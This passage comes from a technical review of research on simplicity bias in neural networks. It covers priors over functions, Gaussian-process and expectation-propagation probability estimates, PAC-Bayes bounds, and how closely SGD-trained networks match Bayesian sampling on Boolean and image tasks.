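Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that image classifiers are too big for the full analysis they carried out on Boolean functions, but argue that the strong similarities between the two systems suggest the same principles apply. In both, increasing the weight scale moves P(K) towards complex functions and raises the error on simple targets, and the difference between networks shrinks on harder targets. The evidence for these similarities is much more limited for images.

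| | Seven-input Boolean functions | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws per network | 10^8 | 20,000 |
| Complexity scores for P(K) | LZ, entropy and formula length | CSR only |
| Do the recorded outputs fix the score? | Yes | No |
| Uniform baseline | Sampled, with exact values for the simplest functions | None |
| Complexity of the target | Known | Unknown |
| Prediction of training results from P(K) | Tested | Not possible |

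The argument also requires the image data to be simple. As support, Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, vary along about 35. The images therefore occupy a small part of the space of possible pictures, but CSR depends on how often the correct label changes within that part, which these estimates do not measure.

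The journal's referees questioned the step from Boolean functions to images. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee called the image results preliminary and not solid enough to support the claims. Another, who later recommended publication, also called this part preliminary and described CSR as a heuristic. The researchers replied that complexity is harder to control and measure in images, and that the point of their approach is to extrapolate from a simple, tractable model. They compared it to the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet that physicists use to understand real ones.

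They also added an experiment with 128 binary inputs, training ten-layer networks on up to 16,384 of the roughly 3 × 10^38 possible input combinations. Networks with weight scales of 1 and 2 learned to copy the first input, while those with larger scales began to do so only with more data. None learned the most complex targets. This is good evidence that the pattern in the errors is not confined to tiny input spaces. But they did not measure P(K) for these networks, so the experiment does not fill the gap in the image results.

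More seriously, changing the weight scale changes more than the prior. Mingard and colleagues found that P(f) barely depends on the weight scale in one example, which used ReLU networks on Boolean data. When they trained these networks with squared-error loss, which pulls the raw outputs towards fixed target values, large initial weights still made generalisation worse. They attribute this to smaller margins, meaning the trained network's outputs are closer to the point where its label would change. Worse generalisation at large weight scales is therefore not enough to show that a weaker simplicity bias is responsible.

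The image experiments used cross-entropy loss. ReLU networks trained with that loss did well on simple Boolean targets even at large weight scales. This favours the researchers' explanation, but they report no matching test on images. Training ReLU networks on MNIST at the same scales would test this directly. If CSR values and error rose for tanh networks but changed little for ReLU networks, the case for the prior as the cause would be much stronger.

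### Controls for the score

The simplest improvement would be to measure the CSR at several radii rather than one. Researchers could estimate the distance from each image to the nearest boundary. The CSR at any radius is then the fraction of images within that radius of a boundary, so a single set of searches gives the whole curve of CSR against radius. If the network with smaller weights had a lower CSR across a wide range of radii, the result would not depend on an arbitrary choice of radius. If the curves crossed, neither network would be simpler in general.

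A second score that depends only on the labels would solve the problem of the missing count. For example, researchers could arrange the 1,000 images in a chain, with similar images next to each other, and count how many times the network's label changes along it. They would have to fix the chain without looking at the true labels. The number of ten-class labellings with exactly k changes is

10 × C(999, k) × 9^k

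There are 10 × C(999, k) × 9^k labellings with k changes, because the first label has ten options, the changes can fall on any k of the 999 links, and each change has nine possible new labels. Ten labellings have no changes and 89,910 have exactly one. If every labelling were equally likely, the number of changes would average 899, with a standard deviation of about 9.5.

The 20,000 random networks would then give P(K) on a scale with a known uniform baseline. Dividing P(K) by the number of functions at each level would give the average P(f) there, for the levels that the sample reaches. The correct labelling would also have a score, so researchers could see whether trained networks find simpler or more complex labellings. The result would depend on the order of the chain, much as LZ complexity depends on the order of the inputs, so researchers would need to repeat the measurement with several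 chains.

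## Calculating the probability of a labelling too rare to sample

A network with random weights might give 1,000 photographs a particular set of labels with a probability of about 10^−260. That is too low for the labelling to appear twice in any practical sample, and a histogram of CSR cannot supply its probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore estimated P(f) from the mathematics of very wide networks. Their method needs no repeats, so it gives the most direct evidence about P(f) for image classifiers. But it relies on several approximations, and at this scale a modest error in the logarithm of a probability makes the probability wrong by an enormous factor.

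### Why a wide network has jointly normal outputs

In a network with one hidden layer, the raw output is a sum with one term for each hidden unit. When the weights are random, these terms are independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a normal distribution as the layer gets wider. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), following a result by Radford Neal from the 1990s, applies the same argument to the whole function. The network is a sum of many independent random functions, so its outputs on any fixed list of inputs become jointly normal. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Later proofs extend the result to deep, convolutional and residual networks.

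A joint normal distribution centred on zero depends only on the variance of each output and the covariance of each pair. For 1,000 images that makes 500,500 numbers, however many weights the network has. The rule that gives these numbers is the kernel, which depends on the architecture and on the spread of the random weights. For one wide layer of ReLU units without threshold terms, the correlation between the outputs for two inputs depends only on the angle θ between them:

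correlation = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

Two inputs at right angles get a correlation of 0.32, and two inputs 60 degrees apart get 0.61. A perceptron would give them 0 and 0.5, so the hidden layer makes it more likely that both inputs get the same label.

For the many architectures that have no such formula, researchers can run randomly weighted networks on the images and measure the covariances, as Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) did in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*. This is far easier than sampling labellings, because every network contributes to every covariance.

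### From two inputs to a thousand

The probability of a labelling is the share of the joint normal distribution in which every output has the right sign, positive for a label of 1 and negative for a label of 0. For two inputs whose outputs have correlation ρ, the region where both are positive is a wedge once we rescale the distribution to be circular, and its share is

P(both labels are 1) = (90° + arcsin ρ) / 360°

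With no correlation, each of the four labellings has probability 1/4, which is the uniform baseline. With a correlation of 0.5, the labellings 11 and 00 each have probability 1/3, and 01 and 10 each have probability 1/6.

The two-weight perceptron provides a check on this calculation, because its raw outputs are exactly normal. On inputs 10 and 11 they are w₁ and w₁ + w₂, which have a correlation of 0.71. Both outputs are positive in a 135-degree wedge of the weight plane, so both labels are 1 with probability 3/8. The two functions that give these labels, 0111 and 0011, have probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, which also add up to 3/8.

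No general formula of this kind exists for four or more inputs, but one special case shows how widely the probabilities can vary. If every pair among 1,000 outputs has a correlation of exactly 0.5, the number of 1s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The labelling with only 1s then has probability 1/1,001, which has a natural logarithm of −6.9. About 10^299 labellings have 500 of each class and share that same probability equally, so each has a log-probability of −696. Under the uniform baseline, every labelling has probability 2^−1000, or a log-probability of −693. In a real network the correlations vary from pair to pair, which favours labellings that put similar images in the same class.

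For general correlations, researchers replace the region of allowed outputs with something they can integrate. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable set of outputs compatible with the labels and fits a bell curve to the peak there. Expectation propagation (EP) handles the sign conditions one at a time, matching averages and variances.

The two-input case with correlation 0.5 shows how a step of EP works. The first output is positive half the time, and when it is positive it has an average of 0.80 and a variance of 0.36. EP replaces this lopsided distribution with a bell curve that has the same average and variance. The second output then has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.84, and a bell curve with those values is positive 66.8% of the time. Multiplying this by the one-half chance that the first output is positive gives a probability of 0.334 that both are positive, close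 to the exact 1/3. With more inputs, EP goes through them repeatedly, adjusting each replacement to fit the others until they stop changing.

The error in this step is only 0.24%, but if 1,000 steps each had an error of that size in the same direction, the final probability would be wrong by a factor of about 11. Computing time also limits the method. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that it grows with the cube of the number of inputs, and they put the practical limit at around 100,000 inputs.

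### Probability and complexity on CIFAR-10

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. They drew 250 sets of random weights for a four-layer convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. For each draw, they recorded the labelling, estimated its probability with the Gaussian process, and measured the network's CSR on the same images. Labellings from networks with a low CSR had higher estimated probabilities, and the researchers describe the correlation as remarkably good.

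This is evidence of simplicity bias in P(f). But as with the MNIST histograms, a low CSR may only mean that a network gives nearly every image the same label, and such labellings are also very probable, as in the special case above. The plot does not separate this effect from a preference for simple patterns among balanced labellings.

A similar experiment in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* avoids this problem. It used 10,000 MNIST images, labelled by whether the digit is even or odd, and generated 100 labellings by randomly flipping anywhere from none to all of the labels. Random flips leave the two classes close to equal in size, so label balance can explain little of the variation. Labellings with a lower CSR again had a higher estimated probability. But the researchers had to train a network to produce a chosen labelling before they could measure its CSR, so the scores also reflect how training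 leads the network to classify inputs between the images.

### How large the errors are

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption of infinite width on ten MNIST images, few enough for sampled labellings to recur. They drew 10^7 networks with two hidden layers of 784 ReLU units and compared how often each labelling appeared with its frequency in the same number of draws from the matching Gaussian process. The frequencies agreed very closely. Because they sampled from both distributions directly, the test did not use expectation propagation (EP) or the Laplace approximation.

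In a separate comparison on ten images, the probabilities calculated by EP and by Laplace both correlated with the network's frequencies. With 1,000 inputs there were no frequencies to compare with, so the researchers compared the two approximations with each other and found that their log-probabilities differed by less than about 10%. This difference gives an idea of the likely error, but the actual error could be larger because both methods fit a Gaussian to the same region and could be wrong in the same direction.

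Changing a log-probability of −600 by ten per cent shifts it by 60, which changes the probability by a factor of e^60, or about 10^26. The table shows how this affects comparisons with the uniform baseline of −693.

| Estimated log-probability | Range if it is up to 10% off | Compared with the uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −110 to −90 | at least 10^253 times likelier |
| −600 | −660 to −540 | at least 10^14 times likelier |
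| −650 | −715 to −585 | could be likelier or rarer |

Inexact estimates are still enough to rank labellings whose log probabilities differ greatly. A labelling estimated at −300 is more probable than one at −600 even if both estimates are off by 10% in opposite directions. But the order of labellings at −600 and −620 is uncertain unless the errors are similar for both.

This error is too large for the estimates to determine the shape of P(K). In the worked model, changing the exponent of P(f) by 10%, which is as much as the approximations disagree, turned a flat P(K) into one dominated by complex functions. The CIFAR-10 estimates can support a strong bias towards simple labellings, but they cannot show whether this bias cancels the growth in the number of labellings with complexity.

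The published accounts disagree on the direction of the error. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote that EP appeared to overestimate probabilities. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* concludes, on better evidence, that EP underestimates them. It compares EP's estimates with accurate probabilities, obtained by drawing 10^10 sets of weights for the small seven-input ReLU network and keeping those that fitted 32 training examples. EP's estimates were close for some of the simplest functions but much too low for more complex ones. For the most complex targets, sampling from the EP approximation never produced the same function twice. Even these targets were fairly simple compared with most seven-input functions, because the network had to produce them often enough to count.

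If EP has the same fault on images, it makes complex labellings look rarer than they are and so exaggerates simplicity bias. The error would not create a correlation where none exists, provided it grows steadily as the true probability falls. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* therefore treats EP as reasonably good for relative probabilities and less good for absolute ones.

Another check is whether the estimated probabilities add up to 1. For a fully connected network given 10,000 MNIST training images, the researchers estimated the total probability of all 2^100 labellings of 100 test images at about 0.1. In later comparisons they corrected such shortfalls by multiplying every probability by a constant, which was 3.59 for the MNIST network but 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews.

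### The probability of fitting the training set

When the inputs are the training set and the labels are correct, the same calculation gives the probability that random weights fit every training example. This probability is the marginal likelihood, P(S), which equals the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how well the network's bias suits the data.

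A high P(S) is a reason to expect good generalisation. A function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs fits 100 random training examples with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Functions with at least that much error therefore contribute, together, at most 0.003% to P(S) on average. If random weights fit the training set 1% of the time, nearly all of that probability must come from functions with smaller errors.

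PAC-Bayes theorems make this argument precise. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds for most training sets rather than all of them. The version that Valle Pérez and colleagues used is

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of training examples and ε is the average error of functions drawn from the posterior. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set.

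They computed the bound for networks trained on 10,000 images. They gave the first five classes of each dataset one label and the other five a second label, so guessing would give an error of about 0.5.

| Dataset | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
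| CIFAR-10 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

The bounds are well above the errors but correctly order the datasets by error. Both the bounds and the errors rose when the researchers replaced more of the training labels with random ones. Many earlier bounds for neural networks exceeded 1, the highest possible error rate, and so ruled nothing out.

The bounds can be inverted to estimate P(S). For 10,000 images the uniform baseline has a log-probability of −6,931, which gives a bound of 0.50. If δ is 5%, the MNIST bound of 0.134 corresponds to a log-probability of about −1,430, so random weights fit the correct labels far more often than coin tosses would, and no plausible error in EP could change that. The CIFAR-10 bound of 0.485 corresponds to about −6,620, which is within 5% of the baseline. Given the 10% disagreement at 1,000 inputs, this estimate is too imprecise to show that random weights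 fit the true CIFAR-10 labels more often than coin tosses would. For the fully connected network the estimate is about −7,280, which is below the baseline, even though the trained network did much better than guessing.

Even with an exact value of P(S), some of the gap between the bound and the error would remain. P(S) is the product of the probabilities of predicting each training label correctly after seeing the earlier ones. The early predictions are poor because they follow few examples, and the bound includes them all. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that if the error falls as m^−α, with α between 0 and 1, then under mild conditions the bound eventually falls at the same rate but stays higher by a constant factor. Under one more condition, that factor is 1/(1 − α), so the bound is twice the error when α is 0.5.

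Valle-Pérez and Louis also derived a version of the bound that covers almost every function drawn from the posterior, instead of only the average, and tested it on 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound tracked how quickly error fell with more data, and it correctly ranked three ways of combining neighbouring signals in a convolutional network. The differences between the more advanced architectures were small, and they could not tell whether the remaining mismatches came from the theory or from errors in EP.

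These successes support the idea that P(f) favours the correct labels of real datasets, but they do not show that it favours simple labels, because the bound does not include a complexity score. The theorem also assumes that training picks functions in proportion to P(f), and Louis notes that the proof covers only the case where this sampling is exact. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue in *Almost Bayesian* that SGD approaches a modified version of this sampling.

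P(S) and the bound are closely linked mathematically. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) shows that, for one common measure of error, minimising a PAC-Bayes bound is the same as maximising the marginal likelihood. But *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) cautions that the best modern PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only limited connections to the marginal likelihood or generalisation. A good bound is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate of P(S) used to compute it is accurate.

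### Width, learned features and the spread of the weights

The ten-image check used layers with 784 units. At 1,000 images, the same layers would have fewer units than inputs, and recent theory suggests that this ratio matters. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, study the distance between a network with one hidden layer and its Gaussian process. For polynomial activations, they show that an existing upper bound on this distance grows no faster than √(n/m), where n is the number of inputs and m is now the width. The width must therefore grow at least as fast as the number of inputs for the bound to be informative. The approximation may still hold at 1,000 images, since the true distance may be much smaller than the bound.

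Even a tight limit of this kind on the Wasserstein distance would barely constrain the probabilities of rare labellings. The distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Raising the log-probability of one labelling from −600 to −500 moves almost no probability, so two distributions can be extremely close by this measure while their probabilities for that labelling differ by a factor of 10^43.

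Experiments on finite-width networks have not filled the gap. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) plots 100 trained networks of width 700 and 100 of width 1,000 against the range predicted by the Gaussian process. Each network took a single number as input and was trained on two points. The plots are a useful illustration of the theory, but they do not test the probability of a long labelling.

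The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning, in which training changes what the hidden layers respond to, because its kernel is fixed before the network sees any data. This omission matters for the error bound, where the Gaussian process is used in place of a trained network, but not for estimating P(f), because random networks have not learned any features. Valle-Pérez and Louis add that their estimates cannot reflect layer width or the choice of training method.

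Researchers have to choose the spread of the random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that most trends held across different choices, but with a standard deviation parameter of 1, the fully connected network had a higher bound for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, even though its error was lower on MNIST. For their reported results, they used a value of 10 for that network and 1 for the convolutional one. When they used the spread they measured in trained weights, which was about ten times smaller, the bounds exceeded 0.5 even with correct labels.

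Some of this sensitivity may come from the calculation rather than the network. The 2018 estimates replaced the sharp step between labels 0 and 1 with a smooth curve, which is equivalent to adding random noise of variance 1 to each output. If the outputs have variance 1, the noise cuts a correlation of 0.9 to 0.45 and moves the labelling probabilities towards the uniform baseline. If they have variance 100, the noise has little effect. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compared the smooth curve with the sharp step for 100 MNIST labellings and found that the log-probabilities differed by at most 0.58%. That test used only one choice of weights and pixel scale, so the effect could still be larger where the outputs are small.

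## Whether trained networks inherit the bias

The probabilities in the previous sections belong to networks with random weights, but the networks people use are trained ones. A bias in P(f) helps to explain their performance only if it survives training. Three distributions of complexity are easy to confuse here:

- P(K) describes networks with random weights.
- P(K|S) describes networks whose random weights happen to fit a training set S. The bar means "given".
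- P_SGD(K|S) describes networks that SGD has trained until they fit S.

P(f) determines P(K|S) completely, through Bayes' rule. Only experiments can show how close P_SGD(K|S) comes to it.

### What the data do to the prior

Bayes' rule for a single function is

P(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

The likelihood P(S|f) is the probability of the training labels if f produced them. If we accept only functions with zero training error, the likelihood is 1 for every function that fits all the training labels and 0 for every other function. The posterior of a function that fits them is therefore P(f)/P(S), where the marginal likelihood P(S) is the same for all such functions.

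The data can only remove functions, so if one fitting function had a million times the prior probability of another, it also has a million times the posterior probability. P(K|S) can still look very different from P(K), because the data remove a larger share of some complexity levels than of others.

The earlier model, with 2^K functions at each level K from 0 to 100, shows how this works. A function unrelated to the target f matches each training label with probability 1/2, so after m examples, the unrelated functions that still fit hold about 2^(−m) of the unrelated functions' original probability. The target fits every example, so it keeps its full probability, P(f). It outweighs the remaining unrelated functions combined once m exceeds −log₂ P(f). The table gives this threshold for targets at three levels.

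| Strength of bias, a | Target at level 10 | Target at level 40 | Target at level 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform baseline) | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 55 | 95 |
| 1 | 17 | 47 | 97 |
| 1.2 | 15 | 51 | 111 |

A space of this size corresponds to about 101 inputs with binary labels, so a figure of 101 or more means the learner has to see every input. With a = 1, where P(K) is flat, each target needs about seven more examples than its complexity. A weaker bias nearly doubles the number of examples needed for the simple target, and a stronger one makes the complex target unlearnable. The model leaves out functions that agree with the target on most inputs, and including them would make a learner partly right after far fewer examples.

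No value of a is best for every target. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, which Mingard and colleagues discuss in their 2023 preprint, all learners perform equally well when averaged over all possible targets. A learner that beats chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on some complex ones, though the shortfall on each can be tiny because there are so many of them.

### Training on Boolean functions

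Mingard and colleagues tested trained networks on the seven-input system, using the ten-layer tanh networks from their sampling experiments. They chose a target function, trained a network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it first got all 64 right, then counted its mistakes on the other 64. They did this 1,000 times for each target at each weight scale, with new initial weights and a new random choice of training inputs each time.

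Ordinary SGD often fails to reach zero error on such small Boolean tasks, so the researchers used advSGD, a variant that Valle Pérez and colleagues devised for this purpose. It tracks how badly the network has recently done on each example and trains more often on the worst ones.

The comparison included an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly from the functions that fit the training data and so does no better than guessing. Networks with weight scale 1 made far fewer errors on simple targets than those with scale 8, but both did poorly on very complex targets.

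At scale 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while at scale 8 the learned functions were typically more complex. This is consistent with the priors, since P(K) is nearly flat at scale 1 and rises steeply at scale 8. The preprint reports similar results when all 1,000 runs used the same training set, so the variation between runs comes largely from the initial weights and the training process.

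The argument from the model gives a rough estimate of how many more examples a network needs at scale 8. Each constant function has an estimated probability of 3 × 10^−14 at that scale, or about 2^−45, so a constant target needs about 45 examples to outweigh the unrelated functions. At scale 1, where the most likely functions have probabilities of around 1%, it needs about seven. A training set of 64 is enough for either network to learn a constant function, but at scale 8 the network can learn little that is more complex.

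The way the targets were generated makes the simple ones easier than their LZ scores suggest. The researchers shuffled strings with a chosen number of 1s, which they note favours functions with low entropy. Many of the simple targets therefore have mostly 0s or mostly 1s, and a network could do well on them just by preferring nearly constant functions. The earlier experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues avoids this problem by using balanced targets.

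Results on two functions of five-bit inputs show that trained networks inherit the bias of randomly drawn networks, which is not quite a bias towards low LZ complexity. The first is 1001 repeated eight times, the simple function that never appeared in the random draws. When the researchers trained scale-1 networks on 16 of its 32 inputs, the networks generalised poorly. They did worse than chance on the second function, parity, probably because they tend to give neighbouring inputs the same label.

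### Discarding functions above a complexity limit

A separate experiment measured how much of the error comes from complex functions that fit the training data. The researchers discarded every function above a maximum LZ complexity. They trained on 100 of the 128 inputs, which left 28 inputs and 2^28 fitting functions (about 268 million), few enough for a computer to list and score.

If the limit is below the target's complexity, the unbiased learner usually has no function that fits the training data. Its error on new inputs is lowest when the limit equals the target's complexity, and then rises roughly in a straight line as the limit rises. A standard theorem explains the line. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of any function that fits m examples is at most

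(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

where |H| is the number of functions the learner may choose from. If that number doubles with each extra unit of complexity, the bound rises by ln 2/100 per unit, or 0.7 percentage points.

The preprint describes training 5,000 neural networks to perfect accuracy and then rejecting those whose functions exceeded the complexity limit. At scale 1, raising the limit above the target's complexity made little difference to the error, because training rarely produced the extra functions the higher limit allowed. At scale 8, the errors from complex functions could be as large as the unbiased learner's.

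A hard limit can therefore make even an unbiased learner generalise, but setting it requires knowing the target's complexity. The scale-1 network gets much of the same benefit without that information. The two networks are difficult to compare directly because the researchers found no scale-1 solutions with LZ complexity above about 70 and no scale-8 solutions below it. Rejecting functions after training also can't show what a scale-8 network would learn if the training itself restricted it to simple functions.

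### Predicting the complexity of learned functions

Mingard and colleagues then tried to predict P_SGD(K|S) from P(K), which they had already measured. They start with Bayes' rule for one function and average it over all training sets of size m. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so

average P(f|S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε)^m / average P(S)

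To get the posterior over complexity, they need the sum of this expression over all the functions at level K. The sum has too many terms to calculate. They replace it with P(K) multiplied by a typical value of (1 − ε)^m at that level, and take this value from the few functions there with the smallest errors:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average over the five best functions at level K. Finally, they rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. They call this the decoupling approximation because the first factor depends only on the network, and the second depends only on the target and the amount of data.

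To find the best functions at each level, they scored all of the about 276 million functions that differ from the target on at most five inputs, and sampled from those that differ on more. One passage in the preprint's appendix describes the selected functions as having the largest errors, but this must be a mistake, since the method relies on those with the smallest.

The predicted histograms captured the main features of those measured from 1,000 trained networks for each of several targets and training-set sizes, at both weight scales. The likelihood factor was identical for the two networks, so only P(K) could account for the predicted difference between them. Averaging over one function or 50, instead of five, changed little.

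This is the best evidence that the measured P(K) is relevant to training. It is less clear why the formula works, because its assumptions can fail badly.

The averaging step treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Mingard and colleagues say this should be accurate if P(S) varies little between training sets. Suppose instead that only two functions matter: a simple one that is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the true function, which has a prior probability 2^20 times smaller. With 50 examples, the simple function fits only 8% of training sets. Only the true function fits the other 92%, so its average posterior is about 92%, but the formula gives about 0.001%.

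Using the best few functions to represent a level causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose two levels each have 1% of the prior, and the five best functions at each make one mistake. If one level contains ten functions and the other 10^20, those five may hold half the probability of the small level but almost none of the large one. The formula treats the two levels alike, so it tends to give too much weight to complex levels, which usually contain more functions, and this may partly cancel the first error.

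A smaller problem also arises at large m. The expression (1 − ε)^m is exact if the same input can appear in the training set more than once, but the researchers drew the inputs without repetition. When the training set contains 100 of the 128 inputs, a function that is wrong on five of the 128 has a 0.04% chance of fitting it, while the formula gives 1.9%.

Mingard and colleagues call the approximation an ansatz, a form they assumed and then tested. In the preprint, they say it would be interesting to find a justification in advance. The test was fair for this system, but its success is not a reason to trust the formula for other networks or larger input spaces.

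They also checked the predictions against a more direct estimate of P(K|S). They trained only the last layer of networks with 16,384 units per layer, using squared-error loss. At this width, the procedure closely approximates sampling from the posterior of a Gaussian process. For three targets and training sets of 32, 64 and 100 inputs, the results resembled both the formula's predictions and the functions learned by ordinary networks with 64 units per layer.

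### How closely SGD follows random sampling

Matching histograms of complexity do not show that training finds the same functions as random sampling, since the two methods could favour different functions of the same complexity. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often training found individual functions with the probability of each under the Gaussian process. Their target function had seven inputs and an LZ complexity of 84, and they trained on 118 of the 128 possible input combinations. The two measures agreed closely, with some scatter, when the standard deviation parameter for the weights was 10, but the agreement was much worse when it was 1.

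*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* extended the comparison to the standard datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and IMDb film reviews, all with two classes. It covered fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, which process text one word at a time.

In the procedure Mingard describes, the researchers trained a network on 10,000 examples, starting from random weights, and stopped after the first pass through the data that ended with every training label correct. They then recorded the network's labels for 100 test examples. They repeated this about 10^5 times to estimate the probability that training finds each labelling, and drew the same number of labellings from the posterior of the matching Gaussian process. There are 2^100 possible labellings, so this works only because both distributions are so concentrated that the same labellings keep recurring.

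For a fully connected network on MNIST, one labelling with a single mistake accounted for about half the probability under both methods. The two methods had average test errors of 1.88% and 1.61%, and the probabilities they gave to individual labellings correlated strongly. The researchers also used expectation propagation to estimate the posterior probability of labellings too rare to sample. Labellings with more mistakes had lower probabilities.

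The paper concludes that SGD is not the primary source of the networks' bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite experiments that also support this conclusion. In some, plain gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, came within a few percentage points of SGD. In others, networks generalised well after training by methods that use no gradients.

The match is still not exact, and similar test errors can hide large differences. The researchers also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, another infinite-width approximation, which describes training all the layers in very small steps. The kernel's average error of 1.69% was close to SGD's. But SGD found each of two accurate labellings about 5% of the time, while under the kernel each had a probability of at most about 10^−5.

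Mingard summarises the relation between training and random sampling as

log P_SGD(f|S) ≈ a × log P(f|S) + constant

where a here measures how training changes the bias and is typically 1 or slightly more. With a = 1.2, a labelling that is 1,000 times as likely as another under random sampling is about 4,000 times as likely after training. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the extra preference for probable labellings was clear. The batch size, the number of examples in each training step, matters too. On MNIST, a smaller batch found the most common labelling more often and had an average error of 2.20%, compared with 2.67% for a larger one.

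### Where training adds something of its own

The agreement weakens on harder data. Mingard trained a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared it with its Gaussian process. The two had similar overall accuracy but misclassified different images. The Gaussian process got two images wrong about 75% of the time, while the trained network got them wrong only about 5% of the time. Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning, which the Gaussian process leaves out. The networks that matched well on MNIST had hidden layers of 1,024 units, and at that width the hidden weights stay close to their starting values.

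Large initial weights produce a different kind of departure, in which the trained networks have much lower error than the Gaussian process. Mingard trained five-layer tanh networks on MNIST with Adam. At weight scale 1, the trained networks and the Gaussian process had nearly the same average error, 0.29% and 0.23%. At scale 5, the trained networks had an average error of 9.8%, while single draws from the Gaussian process had an average error of 41%.

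This does not require feature learning. A raw output drawn from the posterior varies around an average, and larger weights increase the variation. If the average is 1, the output has the wrong sign 2% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 40% of the time when it is 4. The average still has the right sign, so a majority vote over many draws would recover the correct label. Training seems to remove much of the random variation in a single network, so the trained networks behaved more like the vote than like individual draws.

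This result complicates the explanation of the Boolean experiments, in which networks at scale 8 learned functions about as complex as their prior predicted. On MNIST, a much less favourable prior still raised the error, but by far less than random sampling would predict. A posterior calculated from P(f) can therefore accurately predict what training finds at one weight scale but not at another, even for the same type of network.

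The first sign that SGD might add its own bias came in the 2018 paper, where the error bounds got worse with the measured spread of trained weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggested that SGD may find better solutions than random sampling would, perhaps because it favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. They also cautioned that the spread of trained weights depends on the shape of the zero-error region as well as on the prior that best describes SGD.

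Weight decay strengthened a simplicity bias already present in P(f) in a network that Mingard built so that small weights correspond to short logical formulas. Without weight decay, the posterior was very close to proportional to the prior. Adding weight decay moved the weights to settings that random draws rarely reach, and significantly improved generalisation on some simple targets, such as the parity of a few inputs.

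Higher learning rates may have a similar effect in ordinary networks. Mingard estimated an "effective prior" for SGD, the prior that would account for the functions SGD finds if training were exact Bayesian sampling. It followed Zipf's law at low learning rates, like the prior from random weights, but fell more steeply at higher ones, so the most probable functions had a larger share of the probability. Mingard leaves the reason as an open question.

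### Why learned complexity depends on the data

A trained network's complexity depends on its training set as well as its architecture, because the training set determines which functions fit. In the decoupling approximation, the likelihood factor peaks more sharply around the target's complexity as the number of training examples m grows. With few examples, many functions simpler than the target still fit, and a network with a strong simplicity bias will usually learn one of them. More examples rule these out, and the learned function must become more complex until it matches the target.

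How quickly this happens depends on how often the simpler rule fails. A rule that is wrong on 5% of inputs has an even chance of fitting 14 random examples, while one that is wrong on 1% has an even chance of fitting 69. A rare exception therefore takes much more data to learn than a common one, even if both take the same number of bits to describe.

A learner that may make mistakes on the training data can trade accuracy for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues describe the minimum description length principle, which chooses the hypothesis that minimizes the combined length of the hypothesis and the data compressed using it. Suppose a feature takes 20 bits to describe and corrects a rule that is wrong on 5% of examples. Without the feature, correcting the rule's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so adding the feature shortens the total description after about 70 examples. If the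 rule is wrong on only 1% of examples, the corrections take about 0.08 bits per example, and the feature shortens the total only after about 250. A learner that follows this principle uses the simple rule on small datasets and adds complex features as the data accumulate, with no change in its bias.

With correct labels, more training data brings the learned function's complexity closer to the target's. If some labels are randomly flipped and the network still reaches zero training error, the complexity keeps growing as data is added, because the network must also encode the flips. When 10% of binary labels are flipped, describing the flips takes about 0.47 bits per example, so a network that fits 1,000 labels perfectly must encode roughly 470 bits of noise, and one that fits 2,000 must encode roughly 940.

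The Boolean experiments fit this account. Networks with weight scale 1 failed on parity and on the repeated 1001 pattern when they trained on 16 of 32 inputs, but learned the seven-bit versions of both from 100 of 128 inputs. The researchers suggest that the larger training set may be part of the reason. In runs with squared-error loss, extra data also helped networks with weight scales of 4 and 8 more than those with scale 1, presumably because the prior matters less once the data have ruled out most alternatives.

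The preprint reviews several earlier studies that used different measures of complexity and found a similar progression within a single training run, with SGD learning simpler representations of the data first and more complex ones later. The complexity of a trained network therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the amount of data. Mingard and colleagues stopped each Boolean run as soon as the training error reached zero, so their histograms show the first function each run found that fit the training data, and further training could have changed that function.

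## Measuring how much of weight space generalises

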